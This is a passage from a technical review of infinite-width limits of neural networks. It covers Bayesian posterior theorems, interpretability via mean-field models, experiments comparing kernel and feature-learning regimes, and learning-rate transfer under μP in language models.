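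Deep networks need more care because each layer must pass the right signals to the next. The sampled neurons reproduce the few active directions with an error of order 1/√N_0, where N_0 is the number of neurons kept. For the lazy directions, Vaintrob and Hänni replace the learned values with fresh random draws from the prior. If all lazy eigenvalues are below λ_0, this replacement changes the average of any smooth function of the responses at p inputs by at most pc√λ_0, where c measures how strongly the data act on the lazy directions. They show that c is polynomial when the reduced entropy is polynomial.

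The resulting small network agrees with the infinite one at every input, not just on average. It also belongs to a class of networks with polynomially many bounded weights, for which training error and test error nearly agree given enough training examples.

For the other direction, we start from an accurate network with W neurons per layer and clone its neurons. Replacing each neuron with m copies and dividing the weights between hidden layers by √m produces a network of width N = Wm. Under the μP scaling, this wider network computes the same function as the original.

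The prior gives any exact set of weights probability zero, so each copy only has to lie close to its target. For each neuron in a middle layer, this constrains W averages over groups of incoming weights. The other N − W directions stay random and do not lower the prior probability. The negative log-probability per neuron is therefore polynomial in W and d, and so is the reduced entropy.

### Limits of the theorem

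The powers in the polynomial bounds grow with depth, so the theorem is of little use for networks with many layers, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim practical constants. They compare infinite width only with polynomial width and leave the widths in between to the companion paper. The proof also relies on earlier work for the mean-field description of the posterior.

The activation must be bounded, which excludes ReLU. With ReLU, a few neurons can become very large, as the nine specialist neurons did in the parity experiment. The inputs must be uniformly distributed over all vectors with ±1 entries.

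The theorem describes the posterior but does not show that gradient descent, or any other algorithm, finds it in a reasonable time. A target can therefore need few examples and still be very hard to learn in practice. Vaintrob and Hänni's constructions do not preserve depth, so they do not state their result as a theorem about circuits, even though a small network is roughly a small circuit.

### The case for using the limit in interpretability

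Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts. In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren argue that every such explanation compares the network with an idealised model, and that feature-learning limits are a good source of these models.

The main example is addition modulo a fixed number, a task that small networks solve with trigonometric functions. Researchers first found this method by inspecting trained networks. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel later derived it from a Bayesian theory of this kind. They also derived the distribution of the neurons and the share of the data at which the network switches from memorising to generalising.

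Dmitry and Lauren also tested self-consistency directly. They trained a wide network on two-dimensional inputs, and its neurons formed a cloud shaped like a clover leaf. They then trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each reacting only to the finished network. Together the new neurons formed the same shape and reached a very similar loss. When the experimenters used a different network as the background, the new neurons did not align with it. The test used networks with one hidden layer, for which the theory is simplest.

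The theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni strengthens this case by showing that unlimited neurons alone do not let the infinite-width model learn more functions. However, Dmitry and Lauren expect the approach to work best for shallow networks, or for shallow mechanisms within deep ones. They also reject the question of which regime a real model is in, because the regimes exist only at widths that are enormous relative to the data. They think individual mechanisms in a real network can resemble either limit. For example, recognising MNIST digits looks to them like a kernel method, and modular addition looks like the mean-field limit.

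### The ratio of data to width

All the infinite-width limits here hold the dataset fixed while N grows. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) argue in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* that the ratio n/N may be more fundamental than the output scaling for organising the behaviour of finite networks. One reason to take this seriously is that κ² in the posterior formula is the noise variance of a single label divided by n, so adding examples has much the same effect as reducing the noise.

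Their theory covers deep networks in which n and N are comparable. For a fully connected network with one output, it multiplies the infinite-width kernel K by a single number that depends on the data. Across image and synthetic datasets, this rescaling explained 95 to 99 per cent of the difference between sampled finite networks and the infinite-width kernel prediction.

Another experiment compared the output scalings directly, using ReLU networks with four hidden layers and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes. The noise variance per label was 0.1 under the 1/√N scaling and 0.1/N under μP, which keeps the balance between prior and data the same. The μP networks had clearly lower test error, and their last hidden layer sorted the images by class. But nearly all of the improvement came from lower variance between sampled networks, and the average prediction was about as accurate under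 both scalings.

This can happen when the kernel is rescaled. Without noise, the average prediction at a new input x is K(x, X) K(X, X)^(−1) y, where X are the training inputs and y are their targets. Multiplying K by a constant leaves this average unchanged but multiplies the variance of the predictions by the same constant. Averaging the outputs of many sampled networks would therefore remove most of the advantage of μP on this task.

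This evidence is weaker for other networks and larger ratios. In convolutional networks, finite width also changed the average prediction. In fully connected networks with six or more hidden layers and n/N = 2.5, the sampler stayed for a long time on a plateau that the theory predicted well, but then training and test error both dropped suddenly to values the theory does not explain.

The deep linear network is the exactly solvable case, and *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) gives formulas for it that hold for any dataset, depth and widths. Linear networks cannot show what happens when nonlinear neurons specialise, however, and specialisation seems to require more data. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose width is proportional to the input dimension d and whose training set is proportional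 to d², so there are about as many examples as weights. The labels come from a random network of the same form.

One Bayesian calculation uses an output factor of 1/√N, which gives a fixed kernel when the width N grows and the amount of data stays fixed. But with enough examples, an optimal Bayesian learner recovers the hidden weights of the network that produced the labels, and it then predicts better than an optimally tuned kernel. Recovery starts abruptly and spreads from the first layers to the later ones. Practical training algorithms can fail to recover the weights because they may get stuck in worse solutions that the theory also predicts.

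## Experiments on the exponent, from small networks to large models

No single exponent performs best across experiments. When a network is trained on a small dataset for many passes, the better regime depends on the architecture and the data. With fresh data and tuned learning rates, networks that learn features outperform kernel-like ones if training lasts long enough. In large language models, choosing a separate learning rate for each layer can matter as much as the exponent of the output factor.

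### Six exponents on two image datasets

In 2020, Yu and Spiliopoulos trained networks with one hidden layer of 100, 500, 1,000 or 3,000 neurons on MNIST, using six exponents α from 0.5 to 1. At every width, test accuracy rose with α under both the cross-entropy and squared losses, although the squared loss gave lower accuracy overall. Accuracy also rose with α on CIFAR-10, for networks with eight convolutional layers of 64 channels and a fully connected layer on top.

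On MNIST, the gaps between the results for different exponents grew with width. One reason is that the same exponents cover a larger range of output scales in a wider network. Writing the output factor N^(−α) as A/N gives A = N^(1−α). Raising α from 1/2 to 1 then lowers A from 10 to 1 at a width of 100, and from about 55 to 1 at a width of 3,000.

Training accuracy also rose with α, which makes the result harder to interpret. At any fixed exponent of at least 1/2 but less than 1, the infinite-width limit fits the training data perfectly if training lasts long enough. Lower training accuracy therefore suggests that the networks with small exponents had not finished training.

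Higher accuracy after a fixed number of epochs (passes through the data) may partly reflect faster training rather than better features. Yu and Spiliopoulos used the small learning rates that their theory requires, with the constant in front set to 1 for every exponent. Each step changes the output by only about 1/N, so a network with 3,000 neurons needs about 30 times as many steps as one with 100 neurons to make the same progress. By power counting, the largest stable rate is about N times higher at every exponent. Networks near α = 1 also learn faster because their kernels grow more during training.

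But short training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the deep networks that Yu and Spiliopoulos later trained for 1,500 epochs also performed best when all exponents were 1.

Another possible cause is the random function that the network computes before training. With 3,000 neurons and all constants set to 1, its size is 1 at α = 1/2, 0.45 at α = 0.6 and 0.02 at α = 1. This function still affects the network's output on new images after training, so raising α could improve test accuracy by shrinking it, even if the hidden neurons learned nothing useful.

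### Varying the output scale and the width separately

An earlier experiment, in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, avoids both problems. Geiger and colleagues subtracted the initial function from the output and trained each network until it classified every training example correctly by a fixed margin. They varied the output scale over 11 orders of magnitude at several widths. They multiplied the output by 1/√N and an extra factor, and that extra factor times √N equals the A in the output factor A/N.

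The main test used fully connected networks with three hidden layers and 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, split into two groups. The curves of rescaled test error against A coincided for different widths. The transition between kernel behaviour and feature learning occurred at A of order one, which is an output factor of order 1/N. There, the change in the NTK during training became about as large as the initial NTK. The boundary at α = 1 therefore also appears in deep networks of ordinary width, but as a gradual transition.

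The test error matched that of a frozen NTK only when A was above about 1,000. A network with α = 1/2 has A = √N, so it reaches this value at a width of one million. At practical widths, a network scaled by 1/√N may therefore not show kernel behaviour.

Which regime had the lower test error depended on the network and the data:

| Network | Data | Training | Better regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST letters, CIFAR-10 | gradient flow | kernel |
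| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Adam | kernel |
| Fully connected | MNIST, reduced to 10 numbers per image | gradient flow | feature learning, slightly |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Adam | feature learning |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | Adam | unclear, with the best A in between |

Each of these training sets had 10,000 images in two groups. Adam is an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, so the size of a step hardly depends on the size of the gradient.

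Wider networks did better in both regimes, mostly because their predictions varied less between random seeds, with a variance that fell as 1/N. When Geiger and colleagues averaged the outputs of 20 networks, the test error hardly depended on width, so averaging several narrower networks gives most of the benefit of a very wide one.

### Whether the two experiments disagree

On MNIST, the two experiments rank the regimes in opposite order for fully connected networks, but they measure different things. Yu and Spiliopoulos trained on 60,000 images in ten classes, compared accuracy after equal numbers of epochs, and left the random initial function in place. Geiger and colleagues trained on 10,000 images in two groups, compared networks that had all fitted their data, and removed the initial function. The networks also had different depths.

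Differences in training progress and the initial function could therefore explain the disagreement, but neither experiment isolates their effects. A fairer sweep over α would tune the learning rate at each exponent, subtract the initial function and train every network to the same loss.

Geiger and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which convolutional networks learned MNIST from training sets of many sizes n. Feature learning gave a lower test error than the kernel regime at every size, and its advantage grew with more data. The error fell like n^(−1/2) with feature learning and like n^(−1/3) in the kernel regime, so ten times as much data divided the error by 3.2 and 2.2 respectively.

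### When wider networks get worse

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the same kind of exponent and compared networks directly with their own kernel limits. They trained convolutional networks with the NTK scaling to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of generated images that resemble CIFAR-10. The test error fell roughly like n^(−β), with these values of β:

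| Model | β |
|---|---|
| Network of width 16 | 0.276 |
| Network of width 64 | 0.307 |
| Network of width 1,024 | 0.279 |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 |
| NTK of the width-64 network before training | 0.185 |

With 100 times as much data, the error of the width-64 network falls by a factor of 4.1 and that of the infinite-width kernel by a factor of 2.7. Earlier tests at single dataset sizes gave mixed results about which was better. A difference in β helps explain why, since the ranking can change as the dataset grows.

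With a fixed training set of 4,000 images, widening the network first lowered the test error and then raised it towards the error of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer in a second task, classifying the digit in a photograph of a house number as odd or even. That task used a five-layer convolutional network, 1,000 training images and widths up to 4,096.

Widening a network under the 1/√N rule lowers variance but also makes the network lazier. When features help, the gain from lower variance should therefore outweigh the loss of feature learning only up to some width.

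Tripling the learning rate raised β to 0.333, and dividing it by ten lowered β to 0.262. Under gradient flow, the learning rate would change only the speed of training, so some of the networks' advantage seems to come from taking large discrete steps. Even at the lowest of these rates, β stayed above the kernel's value. Vyas and colleagues do not claim that every dataset and architecture behaves this way.

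### Tuned learning rates and fresh data

The sweeps described so far reused a fixed training set. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, gave the network new examples at every step and tuned the learning rate for each output scale. They used μP and divided the output by an additional constant γ, so that A = 1/γ. They varied γ from 10^(−5) to 10^5 in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and in vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images.

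The best learning rate was proportional to γ² for small γ and to γ^(2/L) for large γ, where L is the number of weight matrices. A model with a single repeated weight explains both powers. Let

f = (w^L − 1)/γ,

with w = 1 at the start and a target output of 1. The model reaches the target at w = (1 + γ)^(1/L). At that point the squared loss has curvature

L² w^(2L−2)/γ²,

and gradient descent is stable only for learning rates below 2 divided by the curvature. If γ is small, w stays close to 1 and the limit is proportional to γ². If γ is large, w grows to about γ^(1/L), and the limit is proportional to γ^(2/L).

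The learning rate also has a lower limit. For large γ, the first steps each change the weight by about η/γ, so learning anything in T steps requires a rate of at least order γ/T. No rate is usable once γ^(1−2/L) exceeds T. With five weight matrices and 1,000 steps, this happens at a γ of about 10^5, ignoring constants.

An untuned learning rate can therefore decide the outcome of a comparison between values of γ. Suppose a researcher tunes the rate for a network with five weight matrices at γ = 1 and reuses it at other values. At γ = 0.01, the rate is 10,000 times too high, and training under the squared loss diverges. At γ = 100, it is about six times too low, so the network needs about six times as many steps to start learning.

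With tuned learning rates and enough training, networks with large γ matched or beat those with γ = 1, and kernel-like networks with small γ did worse. The benefit levelled off beyond some value of γ. If training was too short, accuracy peaked at an intermediate γ and fell at larger values, because the loss of a network with large γ stays nearly flat for a long time before it drops. Its hidden layers are already adapting to the task during this plateau.

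Earlier experiments with repeated data had found that very strong feature learning hurts performance, but Atanasov and colleagues did not see this with fresh data. The earlier results still stand for small datasets, where a network can fit the training examples in ways that do not carry over to new images. Large models seldom train on their full dataset more than once, so the fresh-data setting is more relevant to them.

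### Learning rates that transfer between widths

For large models, the main practical use of μP is to reuse a narrow network's learning rate in a wide one, which avoids tuning it separately for the wide network. Simon and colleagues reproduce a well-known demonstration from 2022 with transformers of several widths. With the standard parameterisation, the best learning rate fell as width increased, while under μP it stayed nearly constant.

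The same 2022 work found that μP outperformed the standard parameterisation in a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) showed that other parameterisations also allow learning rates to transfer across widths if each type of layer has its own learning rate. In 2022, only μP had seemed to allow this.

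They trained tens of thousands of transformers on web text for 50,000 steps each, with widths from 128 to 16,384 and up to 26.8 billion parameters. They compared four parameterisations, which are equivalent in pairs before training. In the standard and NTK versions, the effective output weights have size N^(−1/2), as at α = 1/2. In μP and the version they call mean-field, these weights have size 1/N, as at α = 1.

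Under Adam, every weight moves by about the learning rate η at each step. If the N changes that feed into a neuron all push in the same direction, their total effect is Nη, which is why the rates of the hidden and output layers should fall like 1/N in the standard parameterisation. The rate of the first layer, which turns words into vectors, should stay constant. Everett and colleagues also tuned a constant factor for each type of layer at a width of 1,024 and reused these factors at every other width. The losses of the largest models under Adam were:

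| Parameterisation | One rate for all layers | Separate rates | Separate rates and tuned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 |
| NTK | 2.592 | 2.615 | 2.591 |
| μP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |
| Mean-field | 2.638 | 2.630 | 2.633 |

With separate rates and tuned constants, the best base learning rate was almost independent of width. It varied as a power of N, with exponents of −0.05 for the standard parameterisation, −0.02 for NTK and −0.06 for μP. An exponent of −0.05 changes the rate by a factor of 1.3 over the whole range of widths, which is about the spacing between the rates that Everett and colleagues tried. The exception was the mean-field parameterisation, with an exponent of 0.26. They traced its problems to a small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. In very wide networks, the gradients become so small that this constant distorts the updates.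 After Everett and colleagues fixed this, equivalent parameterisations performed very similarly.

The table also shows why μP did better in earlier work. The 2022 comparison gave μP separate learning rates and tuned constants but gave the standard parameterisation a single learning rate. The corresponding losses in the table are 2.599 for μP and 2.625 for the standard parameterisation. When the standard parameterisation also has separate learning rates and tuned constants, its loss falls to 2.572, below that of μP. A standard model with 15.3 billion parameters even outperformed the μP model with 26.8 billion.

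These experiments do not show that 1/2 is a better exponent than 1, because each rule also set the per-layer learning rates and the ranking changed with the optimiser. The lowest loss, 2.566, came from the NTK version trained with a form of Adam that makes each update proportional to the size of the weights.

### How strongly updates align with the signal

All of these learning-rate rules depend on how well a layer's weight changes line up with the responses they multiply. A sum of N such products grows like N if the changes and responses are aligned, but only like √N if they are unrelated. The theory behind μP assumes alignment, because gradient descent builds each update from the responses. With partial alignment, higher learning rates would be safe.

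Everett and colleagues measured the power of N in the products of weights and responses throughout training. This power starts at 0.5 because the initial weights are random. In models of width 4,096 trained with Adam, the output layer's power briefly exceeded 0.9 for μP and the mean-field version and peaked between 0.7 and 0.8 for the other two parameterizations. In the other layers they plotted, it never exceeded 0.8. At this width, a power of 0.8 makes the sum about 780, while a power of 1 would make it 4,096, so they suggested that the usual theory might be too cautious.

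This measurement uses the whole weight matrix, including its random initial part. In the standard parameterisation, the initial output weights can hide the alignment of the updates. Haas, Bordt and colleagues therefore measured the updates separately in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025). They found that alignment often weakened during training but depended very little on width, even after about 2,000 batches. A loss of alignment that is the same at every width changes the best learning rate by a constant factor but doesn't change its exponent.

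The learning-rate sweeps of Everett and colleagues support the same conclusion for ordinary Adam. When they chose exponents for unaligned updates, the best base learning rate still fell with width in three of the four parameterisations, as a power of width between −0.58 and −0.69. Exponents for aligned updates removed nearly all of this dependence. However, the unaligned exponents gave slightly lower losses in several cases, even though their best base rate varied more with width.

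### Why standard networks tolerate high learning rates

Most practitioners use the standard parameterisation with one learning rate for all layers, and the best rate often falls with width N as N^(−1/2) rather than as the 1/N that theory seems to require. When the width grows from 1,024 to 16,384, this means reducing the rate fourfold instead of sixteenfold.

Under gradient descent, the 1/N learning rate keeps the output stable but makes the changes in the hidden layers shrink like N^(−1/2). In a network with at least two hidden layers, raising the learning rate to order N^(−1/2) keeps those changes at order one, but the output grows like √N.

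Haas and colleagues show that the loss function resolves this conflict. As in Golikov's classification, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the outputs stays bounded even when the outputs diverge. Under the squared loss, a large output causes a larger update, which makes the next output larger still.

They prove that, for a learning rate of order N^(−q) and a fixed number of steps, the standard parameterisation behaves as follows:

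| Power q | Cross-entropy loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | stable | stable |
| from 1/2 up to 1 | outputs diverge, but hidden responses and gradients stay bounded | training diverges |
| below 1/2 | training diverges | training diverges |

At q = 1/2, the hidden layers of a deep network keep learning features at any width. This resembles the diverging-output limit that Golikov found for networks with one hidden layer. In tests, fully connected networks and small language models operated in this middle range under cross-entropy loss but not under squared loss.

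Atanasov and colleagues also found that, at small γ, the largest usable learning rate was proportional to γ² under the squared loss but to γ under cross-entropy. If the constants are equal, the two limits differ by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.01. At rates between them, the loss first rose sharply and then came back down.

Haas and colleagues also tested whether this recovery could explain the high learning rates in standard networks. They analysed a linear network with one hidden layer under the squared loss, where a similar recovery is possible. In the standard parameterisation, the network still needed a learning rate of order 1/N to avoid diverging, so recovery alone could not explain the high rates.

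This theory also identifies a possible problem with the rule that Everett and colleagues recommend, which combines standard initial weights with the per-layer learning rates of μP. Under this rule, the outputs grow like √N if the changes in the hidden activations align with the initial output weights. Cross-entropy may make this growth harmless for language models, but Haas and colleagues found that the best learning rate did not transfer across widths on image datasets.

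### Language-model tests from 2026

Recent tests on language models confirm that the best learning rate transfers across widths under μP, at least for a fixed length of training. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) reports a full grid of widths and learning rates for three architectures, with two random seeds per setting. The smallest models had only half a million parameters. In all three architectures, the best learning rate for the smallest model was also best for the larger ones.

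*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) extends the test to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. The router's learning rate stays fixed, while the experts' rate falls like 1/N. This rule transferred the best rate across widths in runs of 5,000 steps, but at a fixed width of 256, runs of 10,000 and 20,000 steps favoured lower rates. The proposed correction divides the rate by the cube root of the number of steps, so a run four times as long would need a rate about 1.6 times lower.

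μP says nothing about this dependence on training time, because its theory fixes the number of steps while the width grows. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites further evidence that transfer works mainly in the early stages of training, and that longer runs also need an adjustment of the weight decay.

The choice of optimiser affects how much μP helps. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) tests it with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and with Muon and Shampoo, which treat each weight matrix as a whole. A μP-style rule kept the best learning rate approximately constant across widths and gave a lower loss than the standard parameterisation as the models became wider. The learning rate transferred less reliably across depths, and with Muon it failed to transfer under one version of the rule.

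The best learning rate can also transfer across model sizes without the tuned models being any better. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tests models with 8 to 24 layers, whose width is always 128 times the number of layers. With Depth-μP, a version of μP that also accounts for depth, the best learning rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016. Without it, the best rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008 as the models grew. After tuning, the losses with and without Depth-μP were about equal at every size, so the benefit of Depth-μP was a shorter search for the learning rate.

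Some projects use μP without searching for the best learning rate at full size, because that search takes too much compute. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) takes its learning rates from the smallest relevant model size and, as a check, measures how the hidden responses scale with width. It argues that transfer works well enough in practice if these responses do not blow up. This check can reveal instability, but it does not establish that the transferred rate is the best one.

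### How close real networks are to an infinite-width limit

The best learning rate can stay nearly the same as a network grows, even when the function the network computes has not converged. In the experiment with Depth-μP, the best rate barely moved between 8 and 20 layers, while the loss fell from about 2.47 to 2.17.

Transfer requires only that the best learning rate settle quickly as the network grows. Simon and colleagues point out that the infinite-width theory does not fully explain why this happens, since the width of a real network is much smaller than its number of training examples. They cite evidence that a few summary statistics of the weight matrices, which approximately determine the best rate, settle at a much smaller width than the rest of the network does.

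A more direct test measures how much the kernel changes during training. Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, did this for fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained the networks with Adam on small training sets, starting from a standard initialisation that leads to the kernel limit. For each width, they measured how much the trace of the NTK (the sum of its diagonal entries) grew relative to its initial value.

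Beyond a certain width, this relative growth fell like N^(−0.8) in the shallower networks and N^(−0.7) in the deeper ones. The powers were similar on all three datasets. Power counting for gradient flow gives N^(−1) at α = 1/2, but Adam takes different steps, so we should not expect exact agreement.

Nikolaou and colleagues also measured the effective number of directions in which the kernel allows the network to learn. This number rose with width and then levelled off, in most cases at about the width where the relative growth of the trace began to fall. They interpret this width, which was about 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10, as the point where feature learning starts to weaken.

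In the language models that Nikolaou and colleagues list, the corresponding layers are between 14,336 and 73,728 neurons wide. If the power −0.8 applied there, widening a layer from 500 to 14,336 neurons would reduce the relative change of the kernel by a factor of about 15. But a transition at 500 neurons in a small image classifier does not mean that these language models are kernel methods. Nikolaou and colleagues warn that the widths at which they saw the transition do not carry over directly to transformers, and that large datasets may delay it. In their experiments with a small network, more training data made the trace grow faster as the training loss fell.

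A model's width and initialisation alone do not determine whether it is close to a kernel method. The learning-rate rule also matters, because standard initial weights can lead either to the kernel limit or to the feature-learning limit of Haas and colleagues.

Tests under μP give better evidence that an infinite-width limit can describe practical networks. Atanasov and colleagues checked that their μP networks trained consistently across widths, and they cite earlier experiments in which such networks approached their infinite-width behaviour at realistic sizes. Simon and colleagues call the general idea the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, and that being finite saves resources but usually worsens performance.

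The image classifiers of Vyas and colleagues performed better at moderate width than in the kernel limit, but this is not enough to refute the hypothesis, which depends on the choice of infinite-width limit. Under the NTK scaling, a network loses its ability to learn features as it widens, so a finite network can do better because it still has some of that ability. A counterexample would need a finite network that outperforms every suitable infinite-width limit, including those that learn features.
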